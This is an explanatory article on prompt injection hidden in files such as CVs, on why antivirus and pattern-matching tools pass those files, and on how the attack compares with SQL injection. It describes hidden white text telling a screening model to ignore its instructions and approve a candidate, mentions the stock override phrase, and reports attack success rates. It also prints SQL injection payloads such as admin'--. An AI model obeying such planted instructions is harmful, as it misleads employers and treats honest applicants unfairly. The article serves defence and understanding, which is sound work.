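# Why antivirus and pattern-matching tools miss malicious prompts hidden in files

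## How a document becomes an instruction, and what older security tools inspect

A hidden prompt is an instruction that someone places in a file, web page or email so that an AI system reads it but a person looking at the same page does not see it. It is a form of prompt injection, which is text that gets a large language model (LLM) to follow an attacker's instruction instead of its developer's or user's. An LLM is an AI model that reads text as a sequence of pieces, called tokens, and predicts what comes next. Businesses give LLMs CVs, invoices, contracts and incoming mail every day, and many of those files first pass through antivirus engines, email filters and programs that watch a computer for suspicious behaviour. The basic design of these tools is older than LLMs, and they usually pass a file with a hidden prompt as clean. That verdict is usually correct, and following one file from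 its sender to the model's decision shows how the attack can still succeed.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that instructs an LLM to score whether each CV meets the job's requirements. In his example, one candidate has added hidden text to their CV, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview.

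In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruiting company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, for hidden text meant to sway automated screening. More than 90% of those contained only hidden keywords, such as lists of skills, and no instructions. The reported shares for the rest imply that roughly 140 CVs contained a hidden instruction, or about one in 1,400. We don't know whether the hidden text helped any applicants, because the CVs came without a record of hiring decisions and the team chose not to test attacks on live systems.

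### From file to prompt

Before an LLM can read a document, other software pulls the text out of the file, a step called extraction. What reaches the model depends on the file format and the provider. According to OpenAI's *File inputs* documentation, the company's interface extracts the text and an image of each page from a PDF and sends both to the model, but it extracts only text from a Word document. Anthropic's *PDF support* page describes the same combination of text and page images for PDFs sent to its Claude models.

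A PDF stores characters along with directions for drawing them, including their font, size, colour and position. Rendering follows those directions to put the page on a screen. Extraction collects the characters and mostly ignores their colour, so white text on a white background reaches the model even though a recruiter can't see it. The case study *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) used this method to hide commands to the LLM in the CV of Jonas Becker, the weakest of three invented applicants for a technical job. Becker had a business degree and had only ever worked as a supermarket cashier. The attack didn't need a bug in the extraction software, which read the white text as it would any other text.

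When a Word file is sent as text alone, the model gets no picture of the page, and nothing in the input shows that one sentence was invisible. With a PDF, the model gets both the text and a picture of the page in which the sentence is missing. It could compare the two, but it may not.

The developer's program then combines the extracted text with the developer's own instructions to form the prompt. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) sets out to improve on a naive design in which the program pastes the CV's text directly after the instructions, with no marker between them. The model receives one sequence of plain text: the employer's order to score the applicant on skills and experience, the applicant's name, job title and list of programming languages, and then the applicant's order to award top marks.

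Barach writes the condition for an attack as a formula. Let *I* be the part of the prompt that holds instructions. An injection then requires

∃ *t* ⊆ candidate text : *t* ⊆ *I*

which means that some stretch *t* of the candidate's text ends up inside *I*. When a program simply pastes the two together the condition holds automatically, and white text or a tiny font is just a way of getting *t* there unseen. The formula is useful, but it takes for granted that a prompt has an instruction region with an edge to it. David C's account of LLMs leaves no room for such an edge inside the model. There is only the text so far and a prediction of the next token. A developer can put markers around the CV and add a warning not to obey anything between them, and this may well lower the odds of a successful attack, but the markers and the warning are themselves more tokens in the same sequence. (Barach's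 measurements cannot say by how much the odds fall with a real model, because they come from a simulated screener with fixed rules about what it obeys.)

Next the model produces its reply, in this case a score and perhaps a short assessment. It predicts that reply from text that includes the hidden sentence, but the sentence may still have no effect. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train modern LLMs to refuse harmful requests, so getting an instruction into the prompt does not guarantee that the model carries it out. The paper adds that getting it into the prompt may be enough if the instruction asks for something the model would do in innocent circumstances anyway. Approving a candidate for interview is such a request, since it is a routine part of the screening system's work.

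Some systems stop there, and a recruiter reads the score. Others use an agent, an LLM connected to tools that let it open files, send messages or run commands. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools it may use. The model returns a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The application runs the corresponding code. It then sends the result back to the model, which either answers or makes another call. For tools of this kind, the model only requests actions, and the application carries them out using whatever access the developer gave it. In the recruiter's system, one tool might change a candidate's status and another might send the invitation.

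### Where the name comes from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, failing at a translation task. The prompt asked the model to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was itself an instruction to ignore the directions above it and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. The next day, Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

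In direct injection of this sort, the attacker is the user, who can mostly just make the chatbot say embarrassing things or reveal its instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) instead put instructions into material that an LLM application was likely to fetch by itself, and named this indirect prompt injection. One of their cases used the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

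Indirect prompt injection turns the user from the attacker into the victim, as Brodt and colleagues put it, and a single poisoned page or document can reach everyone whose application retrieves it. The CV attack is indirect because the recruiter is the user and the applicant never touches the AI system.

Greshake and colleagues argued from their experiments that when an LLM application fetches outside text, processing that text becomes analogous to executing arbitrary code. If they are right, a document with no code in it can work like a program when an LLM reads it. This matters for security software, much of which depends on distinguishing content that runs from content that people only read.

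### The older tools, applied to the CV

*Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines malware as "a program that is covertly inserted into another program" with intent to do harm. According to the handbook, antivirus software detects malware primarily by looking for characteristics of known instances. Products have gained many features in the thirteen years since, but the definition still explains most of what happens to the CV. Suppose the CV is a PDF that has no scripts or links but has one white sentence at the foot of the page.

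The simplest check uses a signature, a fixed fingerprint of a known malicious file. In ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine, a hash signature records a checksum of the whole file, the file's size and a name for the threat, as ClamAV's *File hash signatures* documentation shows. A match means the file is almost certainly one that somebody has already catalogued as malicious. The applicant wrote this CV last week, so the scanner correctly finds no match. The documentation also warns that the method works only against static malware, which stays the same from copy to copy. Any edit changes the hash, so even if somebody had catalogued the CV, it would get through again once the applicant corrected a phone number.

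A byte signature is less brittle. ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* defines it as a fragment of the malware's body written in hexadecimal, with wildcards for the bytes that vary, so it can match the same malicious code inside many different files. The CV contains no fragment of any known malware, so the engine correctly finds no match. An analyst could write a signature for the applicant's sentence, since the engine treats text as bytes like any other, and the documentation even demonstrates the conversion to hexadecimal on an ordinary English question. But that signature would catch only that sentence, in roughly that wording.

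Pattern rules allow more elaborate conditions. In YARA, a common language for writing them, a rule consists of a set of strings and a true-or-false expression over those strings. The introductory example in its documentation flags any file that contains at least one of three given strings. A collection of rules for malware families will correctly find no match in the CV, which belongs to no such family. A rule can also search for English words, such as the stock phrase about ignoring previous instructions. That rule would catch an applicant who used the phrase, but it would also flag an honest security consultant whose CV quotes it, and it would miss an applicant who made the same request in other words. David C advises caution about any defence of this type because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase.

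Older security tools also check for macros and scripts, which are small programs that a document can contain. A macro in a Word file can download and start other software, so Souppaya and Scarfone recommend settings that allow macros only from trusted locations or make the user approve each one. PDFs can contain scripts too. This PDF has none, so a scanner that reports no active content is right. Removing every macro and script from a document would also leave a white sentence in place.

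A sandbox opens a suspicious file in an isolated environment, where an analyst or a program records what happens. The recording exposes malware that starts processes, changes files or contacts a server. Opening the CV only starts a PDF reader, which draws one page, so the sandbox correctly records nothing harmful. The sentence in the CV could only affect a recruitment model loaded with the employer's instructions, and the sandbox doesn't contain one.

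Endpoint monitoring similarly watches activity on the real computer. According to Souppaya and Scarfone, such a product may track network traffic, logs, running processes, file access and configuration changes. When the CV arrives, the extraction program reads a file from its usual folder, and the application sends text to its usual model provider. The monitor records the same activity for every other applicant that morning, so it could not flag this file without flagging all of theirs.

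Data-loss prevention inspects information that is leaving the organisation or going to the wrong people inside it. Microsoft's *Describe data loss prevention* gives its purpose as stopping people from sharing sensitive information inappropriately. Microsoft's *What is data loss prevention?* explains how a product can tell a credit-card number from a laptop's serial number. The product looks for the pattern of digits, computes a checksum that real card numbers satisfy, and searches the surrounding text for keywords, such as a card company's name, or for a likely expiry date. The applicant's sentence contains none of the employer's secrets and is coming into the organisation, so the product has nothing to stop. Even the keyword check only helps identify the digits, and would not assess what a sentence might get an LLM to do.

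The CV probably arrived by email, through a gateway. Souppaya and Scarfone recommend spam filters and blocking attachments with extensions associated with malicious code, such as .vbs, or suspicious double extensions, such as .txt.vbs. A recruitment address exists to receive files from strangers, so a PDF CV would look normal. Gateways also look for phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people into giving up information. Phishing is the older threat most similar to the hidden prompt because it too can work by wording alone, and Souppaya and Scarfone class it among the threats that are not malware. But a phishing filter is designed to protect the recruiter from deception, and this email doesn't try to deceive the recruiter. Its hidden prompt targets the AI system that reads the CV.

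If the applicant uploads the CV to a careers site instead, a web application firewall may inspect the upload for attacks on the site's own software. These are typically database commands typed into a form or scripts planted in a comment. The firewall resembles the network intrusion prevention systems that Souppaya and Scarfone describe, most of which look for attack signatures and compare traffic with expected behaviour. A PDF uploaded through a page built to receive PDFs is expected behaviour and does the website no harm, so the firewall correctly lets it through.

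### When the model acts on it

If the hidden sentence works, the model returns a high score and then a tool call that moves the candidate to the interview stage, and the application runs the call under its own account. The log contains the same entries as for any successful applicant, with the screening service updating the candidate's record and sending a standard invitation. No one has stolen a password or installed a program. An access control that checks whether the service may update candidate records will allow the change, because someone gave the service that permission. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its real privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

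CrowdStrike's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) makes the same point more generally: the AI tool may seem to function normally while it carries out the attacker's instructions in the background. CrowdStrike has an interest in saying so because it sells a product for detecting prompt injection, but the claim follows from the way tool calls work. The same article also describes a case in which the manipulation was visible. An employee tired of recruitment spam put an instruction in a LinkedIn biography telling AI recruiting systems to include a recipe for flan in their messages, and one of them did. The recipe was easy to notice, but an undeserved interview invitation looks like any other, and the only way to find it is to reread the CV and disagree with the score.

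How ordinary the action looks therefore depends on what the attacker wants and what the agent is allowed to do. Brodt and colleagues stress that the possible damage grows with the application's permissions and tools, up to running arbitrary commands where an agent has access to a command line. Greshake and colleagues had already described a personal assistant that reads an email containing instructions, looks up private data and sends it out. Older tools that passed the original document as clean may still detect the effects of such attacks. Data-loss prevention may recognise card numbers in the outgoing message, and an endpoint monitor may react when a coding agent downloads and starts an unfamiliar program. If the attacker asks only for actions the agent performs routinely, these tools have nothing unusual to detect.

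### What counts as a miss

The older tools are still useful. Souppaya and Scarfone call antivirus software highly effective at identifying known malware, which people still send. If the same CV were a Word file containing a malicious macro, several of the checks above could detect the macro. If a hidden prompt tells an agent to fetch a known trojan, an antivirus engine can still stop the trojan.

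These tools also make real errors. Souppaya and Scarfone concede that antivirus software does less well against malware customised for a particular target. Such a file contains a malicious program, which the engine is meant to find, so a "clean" result is false. The vendor can fix the error with a new signature or a better model of suspicious behaviour. For the CV, however, "no known malware" is a true result. The engine missed the hidden prompt only in the sense that the file had an effect its recipient would have wanted to stop. Daily signature updates will not change that unless somebody also widens what the engine tests for.

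Some of this wider inspection needs no understanding of language. Zhang and colleagues first used rules to flag text smaller than about four points or text whose colour almost matched its background, then had an LLM judge whether the flagged passages were attempts at manipulation. The rules run as ordinary software and test whether a person can see the words, which none of the checks that the CV passed did.

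Brodt and colleagues would widen the definition of malware to include a new class, "promptware", meaning prompts that exploit an application's LLM to carry out malicious activity. On that view, a scanner that passes a document carrying such a prompt has made an error. The proposal has some force, because buyers of anti-malware software care about stolen data, whether a program or a paragraph of text was used to steal it. But the new name does not make these prompts easier for an engine to recognise, because the same bytes can be harmless in one document and malicious in another. For example, "Approve this candidate" is harmless in a hiring manager's note but an attack in the candidate's own CV.

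## What SQL injection teaches and where the comparison breaks down

When Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, web developers had been dealing with the older attack for more than twenty years. Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL, and the attack turns a website visitor's text into one of those commands. Defenders first tried to recognise hostile input, much as a YARA rule might search a CV for a stock phrase, but this worked badly. A different kind of fix worked much better, and the debate over the comparison is about whether anything like it could protect an LLM.

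### A login page

Anley (2002), in *Advanced SQL Injection In SQL Server Applications*, demonstrates the attack on a login page that builds its query by joining pieces of text:

```
"select * from users where username = '" + username + "' and password = '" + password + "'"
```

If a visitor enters the name john and the password smith, the database receives this:

```
select * from users where username = 'john' and password = 'smith'
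```

The single quotes mark where each value begins and ends. If a row in the table matches, the program logs the visitor in under the name in that row. Otherwise, the login fails.

Now suppose the visitor enters `admin'--` as the username and leaves the password blank. The database receives this:

```
select * from users where username = 'admin'--' and password = ''
```

The quote after "admin" ends the value early. In Microsoft's dialect of SQL, two hyphens begin a comment, so the database ignores the rest of the line, which is the password check. The database then returns the administrator's row, and the program logs the visitor in as the administrator.

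The database worked correctly here, since the query was valid and one row matched it. The mistake is in the login program, which lets a visitor's text determine where the value ends and the command resumes. Joe (2025), in a mailing-list post about common software weaknesses, lists the flaw under an older official name, "Failure to Preserve SQL Query Structure", which describes the mistake better than "injection".

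### Why lists of bad strings failed

The obvious defence, rejecting suspicious input, can also block legitimate input. Anley gives sample code for a filter that refuses any text containing a single quote, a double hyphen or any of five SQL words, including "select" and "drop". It would stop the attack above, but it would also reject the name O'Brien because of the apostrophe.

A less restrictive option is escaping, in which the program doubles each single quotation mark so that the database treats it as an ordinary character and O'Brien can log in. But rain.forest.puppy had already explained in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (1998) why this fails for numbers. A query that searches for a phone number has no quotation marks around the number, so an attacker can add a command after it without using one.

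Anley adds a less obvious failure, which he calls second-order injection. An attacker registers a new account under the name `admin'--`. The program escapes the quote correctly and stores the name. Later the attacker asks to change their password, and the program fetches the stored name and pastes it into a new query without escaping it. The database then changes the real administrator's password. The programmer had no particular reason to distrust the name, because it came from the company's own database.

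One filter can also undo another. If a program first searches for banned words and then strips out single quotes, an attacker can put single quotes in the middle of the banned words. The search misses the words, and removing the quotes then restores them.

Security vendors sold more elaborate versions of the same idea. In *SQL Injection Signatures Evasion* (2004), Maor and Shulman examined the signatures that web application firewalls used against SQL injection. A typical rule looked for `OR 1=1`, which is always true and so makes a query match every row. An attacker can use `OR 2>1` instead, to the same effect. A broader rule might flag "or" followed anywhere by an SQL keyword or a special character such as `>` or `=`, but it would also flag an ordinary web address that contains the word "order" and a quantity. Similarly, a rule against the word "select" blocks a customer complaining about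 a product they selected, and a rule against single quotes blocks a student who enters "St. John's University" in a form.

Maor and Shulman concluded that a vendor would need either hundreds of complicated rules for each brand of database, which would slow traffic too much, or a few broad rules that would block more customers than attackers. They worked for Imperva, a security company with its own products to sell, but anyone with a database can check their examples by running the queries. Their complaint about speed is probably out of date, but false positives are still a problem. Signatures are still somewhat useful because, as Maor and Shulman granted, they keep out less capable attackers.

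Pattern rules can catch SQL injection more easily than a prompt hidden in a CV. Whatever the attacker types has to produce valid SQL once the program pastes it in, and SQL has a fixed grammar and a limited set of keywords. A hidden sentence in a CV only has to influence a model that can handle paraphrase, bad spelling and dozens of languages. This is why David C warns against deny-lists, which are filters that block known bad content. He also tells buyers to be wary of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

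### Fixing the structure first

The better defence against SQL injection doesn't examine the visitor's text at all. In a parameterised query, the programmer writes the command with a placeholder where each value will go:

```
select * from users where username = ? and password = ?
```

The database parses this first and determines that the command reads one table and makes two comparisons, both of which must hold. The program then supplies the values separately. If the visitor enters `admin'--`, the database searches for a user whose name is those eight characters, quote and hyphens included, and finds no match. The quote can't end the value early because the parsing is already over. According to Maor and Shulman, Microsoft's SQL Server used one internal procedure to prepare the statement and another to execute it.

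OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on web security, puts parameterised queries first among the defences in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* and marks escaping as "strongly discouraged". The guide also explains that a placeholder can hold a value but not a table name, a column name or the sort direction, because those are part of the query's structure, which the database has to settle first. If a visitor needs to choose one of them, OWASP advises the programmer to map the choice to a name from a fixed list in the code. Anley had expressed the same reservation in 2002, warning that an attacker who can influence any part of the query other than the data can probably still take control of the database.

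A parameterised query completely fixes a well-defined part of the SQL injection problem. It doesn't rely on a list of known attacks, so it also works against new ones. It also accepts legitimate input that contains an apostrophe, such as the name O'Brien.

SQL's formal grammar and meaning also make a much better kind of detection possible. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) describes a system built on the proof checker Lean that can compare an original query with an attacker's altered version. If the two would return the same result on every possible database, the injection had no effect. A database on which the results differ proves that the injection changed what the query means. The general problem is undecidable, so no program can settle every comparison, but the question has an exact meaning in each case. Nobody has a comparable definition of what a prompt "means" with and without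 the applicant's sentence.

### A known fix and a slow decline

The 1998 article already pointed to the right fix. It appeared in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on Christmas Day under the name rain.forest.puppy, whom eSecurity Planet's *How Was SQL Injection Discovered* identifies as Jeff Forristal. eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary 11 Years of SQL Injection* (2009) reports a belief that the article was the first public mention of the attack, though Forristal didn't yet call it SQL injection. He had noticed that Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 would run several commands sent together, so a visitor could add their own command to the website's. By his account, Microsoft replied that this wasn't a problem. He advised programmers to double the quotes and to check that numbers really were numbers, but "best of all" was to pass the visitor's input to the database as parameters.

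The industry was slow to act on this. MySQL, a widely used database, added prepared statements, another name for the same mechanism, in 2004. Criminals were slow too. An IBM research manager told eWeek in late 2009 that they had learned to exploit the flaw broadly only in the previous 12 to 18 months. David C puts the peak at around 2010, but the date is approximate, because Database Journal's *IBM Trend Report Shows Decline in SQL Injection* (2010) reported a decline by March of that year. He credits the later decline to a decade of breaches, which led to better defaults, and says websites now rarely have the flaw. NVISO, a security firm that tests websites, explains in *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) that most developers now build on frameworks that handle the database for them, so introducing SQL injection almost takes extra effort.

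SQL injection seems to have declined, at least on websites. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), which uses test data on more than 2.8 million applications, describes it as low in frequency and high in impact. It still ranked second in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. That list comes from MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains the standard catalogue of software weaknesses. It draws on published vulnerability reports for software of every kind, and a flaw that is rare in any one application can still appear in many reports. MITRE (2025) also found that SQL injection was not among the top ten weaknesses behind vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

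SQL injection has not disappeared, and the remaining cases can be very damaging. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) in response to a campaign that exploited the flaw in one file-transfer product and affected thousands of organisations. They called attempts to clean up input "brittle" and urged manufacturers to make parameterised queries the default. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in August 2026 CISA still found various injection flaws among the few weaknesses behind a disproportionate share of real attacks, and that it blamed organisational culture rather than technical difficulty. Many products were still vulnerable more than twenty-five years after SQL injection was first described, even though a complete and well-publicised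 fix existed.

### The wider family

SQL injection is one of several attacks in which a system treats data as an instruction. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with three older flaws and lists what fixed each one. The table below follows the paper's table for those flaws and adds the Office macro virus, with the settings that Souppaya and Scarfone recommended to defend against it.

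| Attack | What carried the attacker's data | What executed it | The boundary that came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Input longer than the memory reserved for it | The processor | Length checks, and memory that can hold data but not run it |
| SQL injection | A form field or web address | The database engine | Parameterised queries |
| Cross-site scripting | A comment or other text shown on a web page | The visitor's browser | Encoding that makes the browser display the text, and a policy on where scripts may come from |
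| Office macro virus | A Word or Excel file | The macro interpreter in Office | Macros that run only from trusted locations or after the user approves them |
| Prompt injection | A CV, web page or email | The LLM, and the application that runs its tool calls | None inside the model so far |

In a buffer overflow, excess input spills into neighbouring memory, where it can overwrite the values that determine what the processor does next. In cross-site scripting, an attacker posts a comment containing a small program, which runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. The fixes for both attacks work like the parameterised query, because they control which bytes can act as instructions without judging whether the bytes look malicious.

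Macro attacks are a little different because Office could always distinguish a macro from the text of a letter, which the file stores separately. Office lacked a good rule for which macros to trust, and one rule that people adopted depends on the user's judgement, so an attacker can get past it by persuading the user to click "approve". Of the four older attacks, this one looks most like a hidden prompt because it also arrives in an office document, but it is a poor guide to the remedy. A company can switch off macros and still read the letter, but it can't do the same with a hidden prompt, which is part of the letter's text.

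Narisetty and colleagues sum up the older cases as "detection lost and structure won". They mention an even earlier case, the telephone network, which once carried its control tones on the same line as callers' voices. Callers could forge the tones, and the industry eventually moved the signals to a separate channel. The slogan describes well what reduced the problem, but it slightly oversimplifies. Detection lost as the main defence against SQL injection, but companies still run web application firewalls, and OWASP still recommends checking input as a second layer even where queries are parameterised.

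### Only the next token

Narisetty and colleagues list the fix for prompt injection as "open" in the last row of their table. David C, the National Cyber Security Centre's technical director for platforms research, doubts that anyone will ever find an equivalent of parameterised queries, the fix for SQL injection. He argues that a programmer can enforce the difference between instructions and data in a database because the engine carries out instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in a query. An LLM handles both in the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, or highlight which part of a prompt is data, but he regards such measures as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology doesn't have.

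One can object that SQL didn't obviously separate commands from data either. ITPro's *FBI and CISA say it's time to delete SQL injection flaws* quotes a description of the flaw in which SQL "makes no real distinction between the control and data planes". This is true of the login page, where the database received a single string with nothing to mark which characters the visitor had typed. The distinction came when programs began to send the values separately from the command, through a second channel. So perhaps somebody only needs to build a second channel for LLMs.

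Researchers have tried to separate instructions from data in LLMs. StruQ, short for "structured queries", marks off the developer's prompt from the data and trains the model to follow instructions only in the prompt. Narisetty and colleagues report that when another team designed attacks specifically against StruQ, the success rate rose to between 80% and 100% on one benchmark and to about 100% on another. The reason for the difference from SQL is fairly clear. Once a database has parsed a query, it can only use a placeholder's value in a comparison, whereas an LLM produces its answer from a single calculation that includes both the developer's instructions and the words of a CV, even if the CV arrived through a separate channel.

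David C's premise doesn't quite prove his conclusion. A person also reads a letter as a single run of words and can usually tell that an order quoted in it is meant for somebody else. A model that only predicts tokens could learn to do the same nearly all the time, and newer models may well be much better at it than older ones. What the premise does establish is that no mechanism guarantees it, whereas the database's parser does give a guarantee. His own wording is suitably careful: it's "very possible" that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection. OpenAI, which has every commercial reason to be optimistic, has said that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", in words that Narisetty and colleagues quote. (Researchers have also looked for mathematical proofs about separating instructions from data.)

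### The confusable deputy

David C suggests treating prompt injection instead as an attack on a confused deputy, a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. In the textbook example, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file, but its users don't. When a user names the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, the compiler uses its own permission to write there and overwrites the bills.

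One way security engineers can fix this is with capabilities, which Narisetty and colleagues describe as unforgeable tokens that identify an object and carry the right to use it. (These are unrelated to an LLM's tokens.) The user must then give the compiler a capability for the output file, not just its name. A user without a capability for the billing file can't provide one, so the compiler no longer has to check whether the request is proper.

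The same fix is harder to apply to the recruiter's system. Suppose the model requests a change to a candidate's status. To check the request against the right person's permissions, the application would have to know whether the recruiter's words or the applicant's words prompted it. The model processes both as one sequence and can't reliably distinguish their effects. This is why David C calls an LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks that with an LLM they can only reduce the chance of confusion and limit the damage. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, the task may be a bad use for an LLM.

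A designer should ask what would happen if an attacker could use the model's tools directly, and should restrict those tools with ordinary software rather than rely on the model. David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An employer wouldn't let applicants change their own status in the recruitment database, so by this rule a model that has just read a CV shouldn't be able to change it either. Somebody else, perhaps the recruiter, would have to do it.

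The rule would stop the automatic interview invitation but wouldn't correct the score. Narisetty and colleagues describe prompt injection in agents with tools as "an authorization problem, not a content problem", which seems right for leaked records and unauthorised payments. It doesn't fit the CV case as well, because if the recruiter reads a false score and then sends the invitation personally, the attack has worked even though every action was properly authorised.

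### How different the two attacks are

Brodt and colleagues also think the comparison with SQL injection is misleading, but mainly because it makes prompt injection sound too mild. They compare the two on ten dimensions: the language of the attack, the media that can carry it, the layer it targets, its root cause, what executes it, whether the outcome is deterministic, the runtime environment, the part of the system the attacker compromises, how far the damage can spread, and the eventual outcomes.

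The table compares SQL injection and prompt injection on ten points, which is more than the argument needs. The target, the executor and the runtime environment all differ because an LLM interprets the text instead of a database engine, and these differences are of little help in planning a defense. The root causes are nearly the same, since both attacks stem from a lack of separation between instructions and input. The differences in media, determinism and how far the damage can spread matter more to a defender.

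SQL injection always consists of text, but Brodt and colleagues list images and audio among the media that can carry prompt injection. Some providers send a model pictures of a PDF's pages along with the text. A filter that reads only the extracted text would miss an instruction that appears only in a picture.

SQL injection is deterministic. The input `admin'--` either works on a given login page or it doesn't, so a tester needs to try it only once. One failed attempt against an LLM shows much less. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, against an automated attacker that adapted its prompts in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some cases were evidently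 much harder to break than others. Even so, a hundred attempts raised the success rate more than tenfold. Someone who can send thousands of emails therefore has many more chances to succeed than an applicant who sends one CV.

The damage from either attack depends on what the compromised program has permission to do. Brodt and colleagues describe the effects of SQL injection as confined to the database, and those of prompt injection as extending across the whole application, including spyware, worms and remote control of the machine. This contrast is less convincing because Anley showed in 2002 how an attacker could go from a web form to running commands on the database server, through a procedure built into Microsoft's product. He noted that the server normally ran under a powerful account, so the attacker could do "a great deal of harm". An LLM that can only return a score is less dangerous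 than a badly configured database server from 2002, but an agent with access to email and a command line could be more dangerous.

Brodt and colleagues also worry that people who think of prompt injection as a kind of SQL injection will expect a sufficiently accurate classifier to solve it. Some people may well expect that, but they would have to ignore the history of SQL injection, where classifying input was the defense that failed. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the paper, has blamed the mixing of data and commands for many security flaws, and Narisetty and colleagues quote him to support the comparison between the two attacks. His positions are compatible, because two attacks can share a cause and still need different remedies.

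### Applying the lessons to a CV

The case against relying on lists of bad strings carries over, and it is stronger for English than it was for SQL. The lesson of second-order injection carries over too. The recruiter's website can store a CV with a parameterised query, and the hidden sentence will then sit in the database without affecting it. Six months later, an agent searches old applications to fill a new vacancy and reads the sentence. Even a good check at upload covers only the uses that somebody had in mind at the time. A system therefore needs to keep track of which text came from applicants, even after the company has stored it.

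Limiting privileges carries over from SQL injection almost unchanged. OWASP notes that a login page needs to read usernames and passwords but not write to the table, so its database account shouldn't have write permission. The same reasoning applies to an agent's tools. A framework for building agents can't give the model a parser's boundary between instructions and data, but it can set a safe default by starting every agent with no tools and making the developer add each one.

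Developers deserve only part of the blame for prompt injection that they do for SQL injection. CISA and the FBI could attribute SQL injection to developers' "inattention to security best practices" because following those practices prevents the flaw. A developer who gives a CV-screening model permission to delete records deserves similar criticism. But a hidden prompt can still manipulate the model's score when the model has no tools, and developers have no equivalent of the parameterised query to prevent that.

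OWASP also recommends converting input to a number, a date or a yes-or-no value wherever possible before using it in a query, since a number can't contain a command. A developer can apply the same idea to the model's output by having the program accept only a whole number from one to ten. The hidden sentence then can't cause the system to send an email or reveal another applicant's details. It can still turn a three into a nine, which the program will accept as a valid score. The login page didn't have this problem because a visitor's name should never change how the database checks a password. A CV is supposed to change the score, so the model can't do its job without being influenced by what the applicant wrote.

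## What formal results say about filtering prompts

David C's doubt that anyone will ever completely fix prompt injection is an engineer's judgement. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that a perfect filter is impossible. It is easy to read too much into their results, because a product that scans documents can be useful without being perfect. Computer scientists have known since 1984 that no perfect virus detector exists, and antivirus software turned out to be useful anyway.

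### The virus that consults its detector

In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Fred Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs. He asked whether some procedure D could examine any program and always report correctly whether it is a virus. Suppose D exists. Then somebody can write a program that runs D on itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

```
if D reports that this program is a virus: do nothing
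otherwise: infect another program
```

Suppose a procedure D could always tell whether a program is a virus. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself and infects other programs only if D reports that it is harmless. If D reports that the program is a virus, it infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If D reports that it is harmless, it infects other programs, so it is a virus. D is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

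Cohen's proof needs only one program that the detector gets wrong, and he acknowledged that "any particular virus can be detected by a particular detection scheme". His sample virus had the number 1234567 on its first line, so a computer could block it by refusing to run any program that began that way. The attacker could then change the number, and the defender would need a new rule. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and missed viruses in order to catch many others, and the antivirus industry that followed broadly worked this way.

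Evans (2017) points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a detector can avoid missing any virus by flagging every program, or avoid false alarms by flagging none. Cohen's proof rules out only a detector that is right about every possible program, and it doesn't establish how often a good detector must be wrong. In *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, Bergstra and Ponse (2004) defined a related kind of risk assessment that a program can carry out correctly for a large class of program behaviours.

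Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, apply the same kind of reasoning to guards that check a language model's output. They assume a model that can produce any string of text. A guard can then block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can correctly determine whether any given output is permitted. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is not, so any guard for it will misjudge infinitely many outputs.

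A guard can make errors on infinitely many outputs and still rarely be wrong in practice. Amer and colleagues show this by taking a finite set of outputs large enough to cover, say, 99.9% of ordinary use. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs in that set blocks everything forbidden and is almost never wrong in ordinary use. However, building it requires knowing which outputs in the set are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can work that out for every such set. Amer and colleagues add that a low average error is less reassuring when an attacker chooses the inputs.

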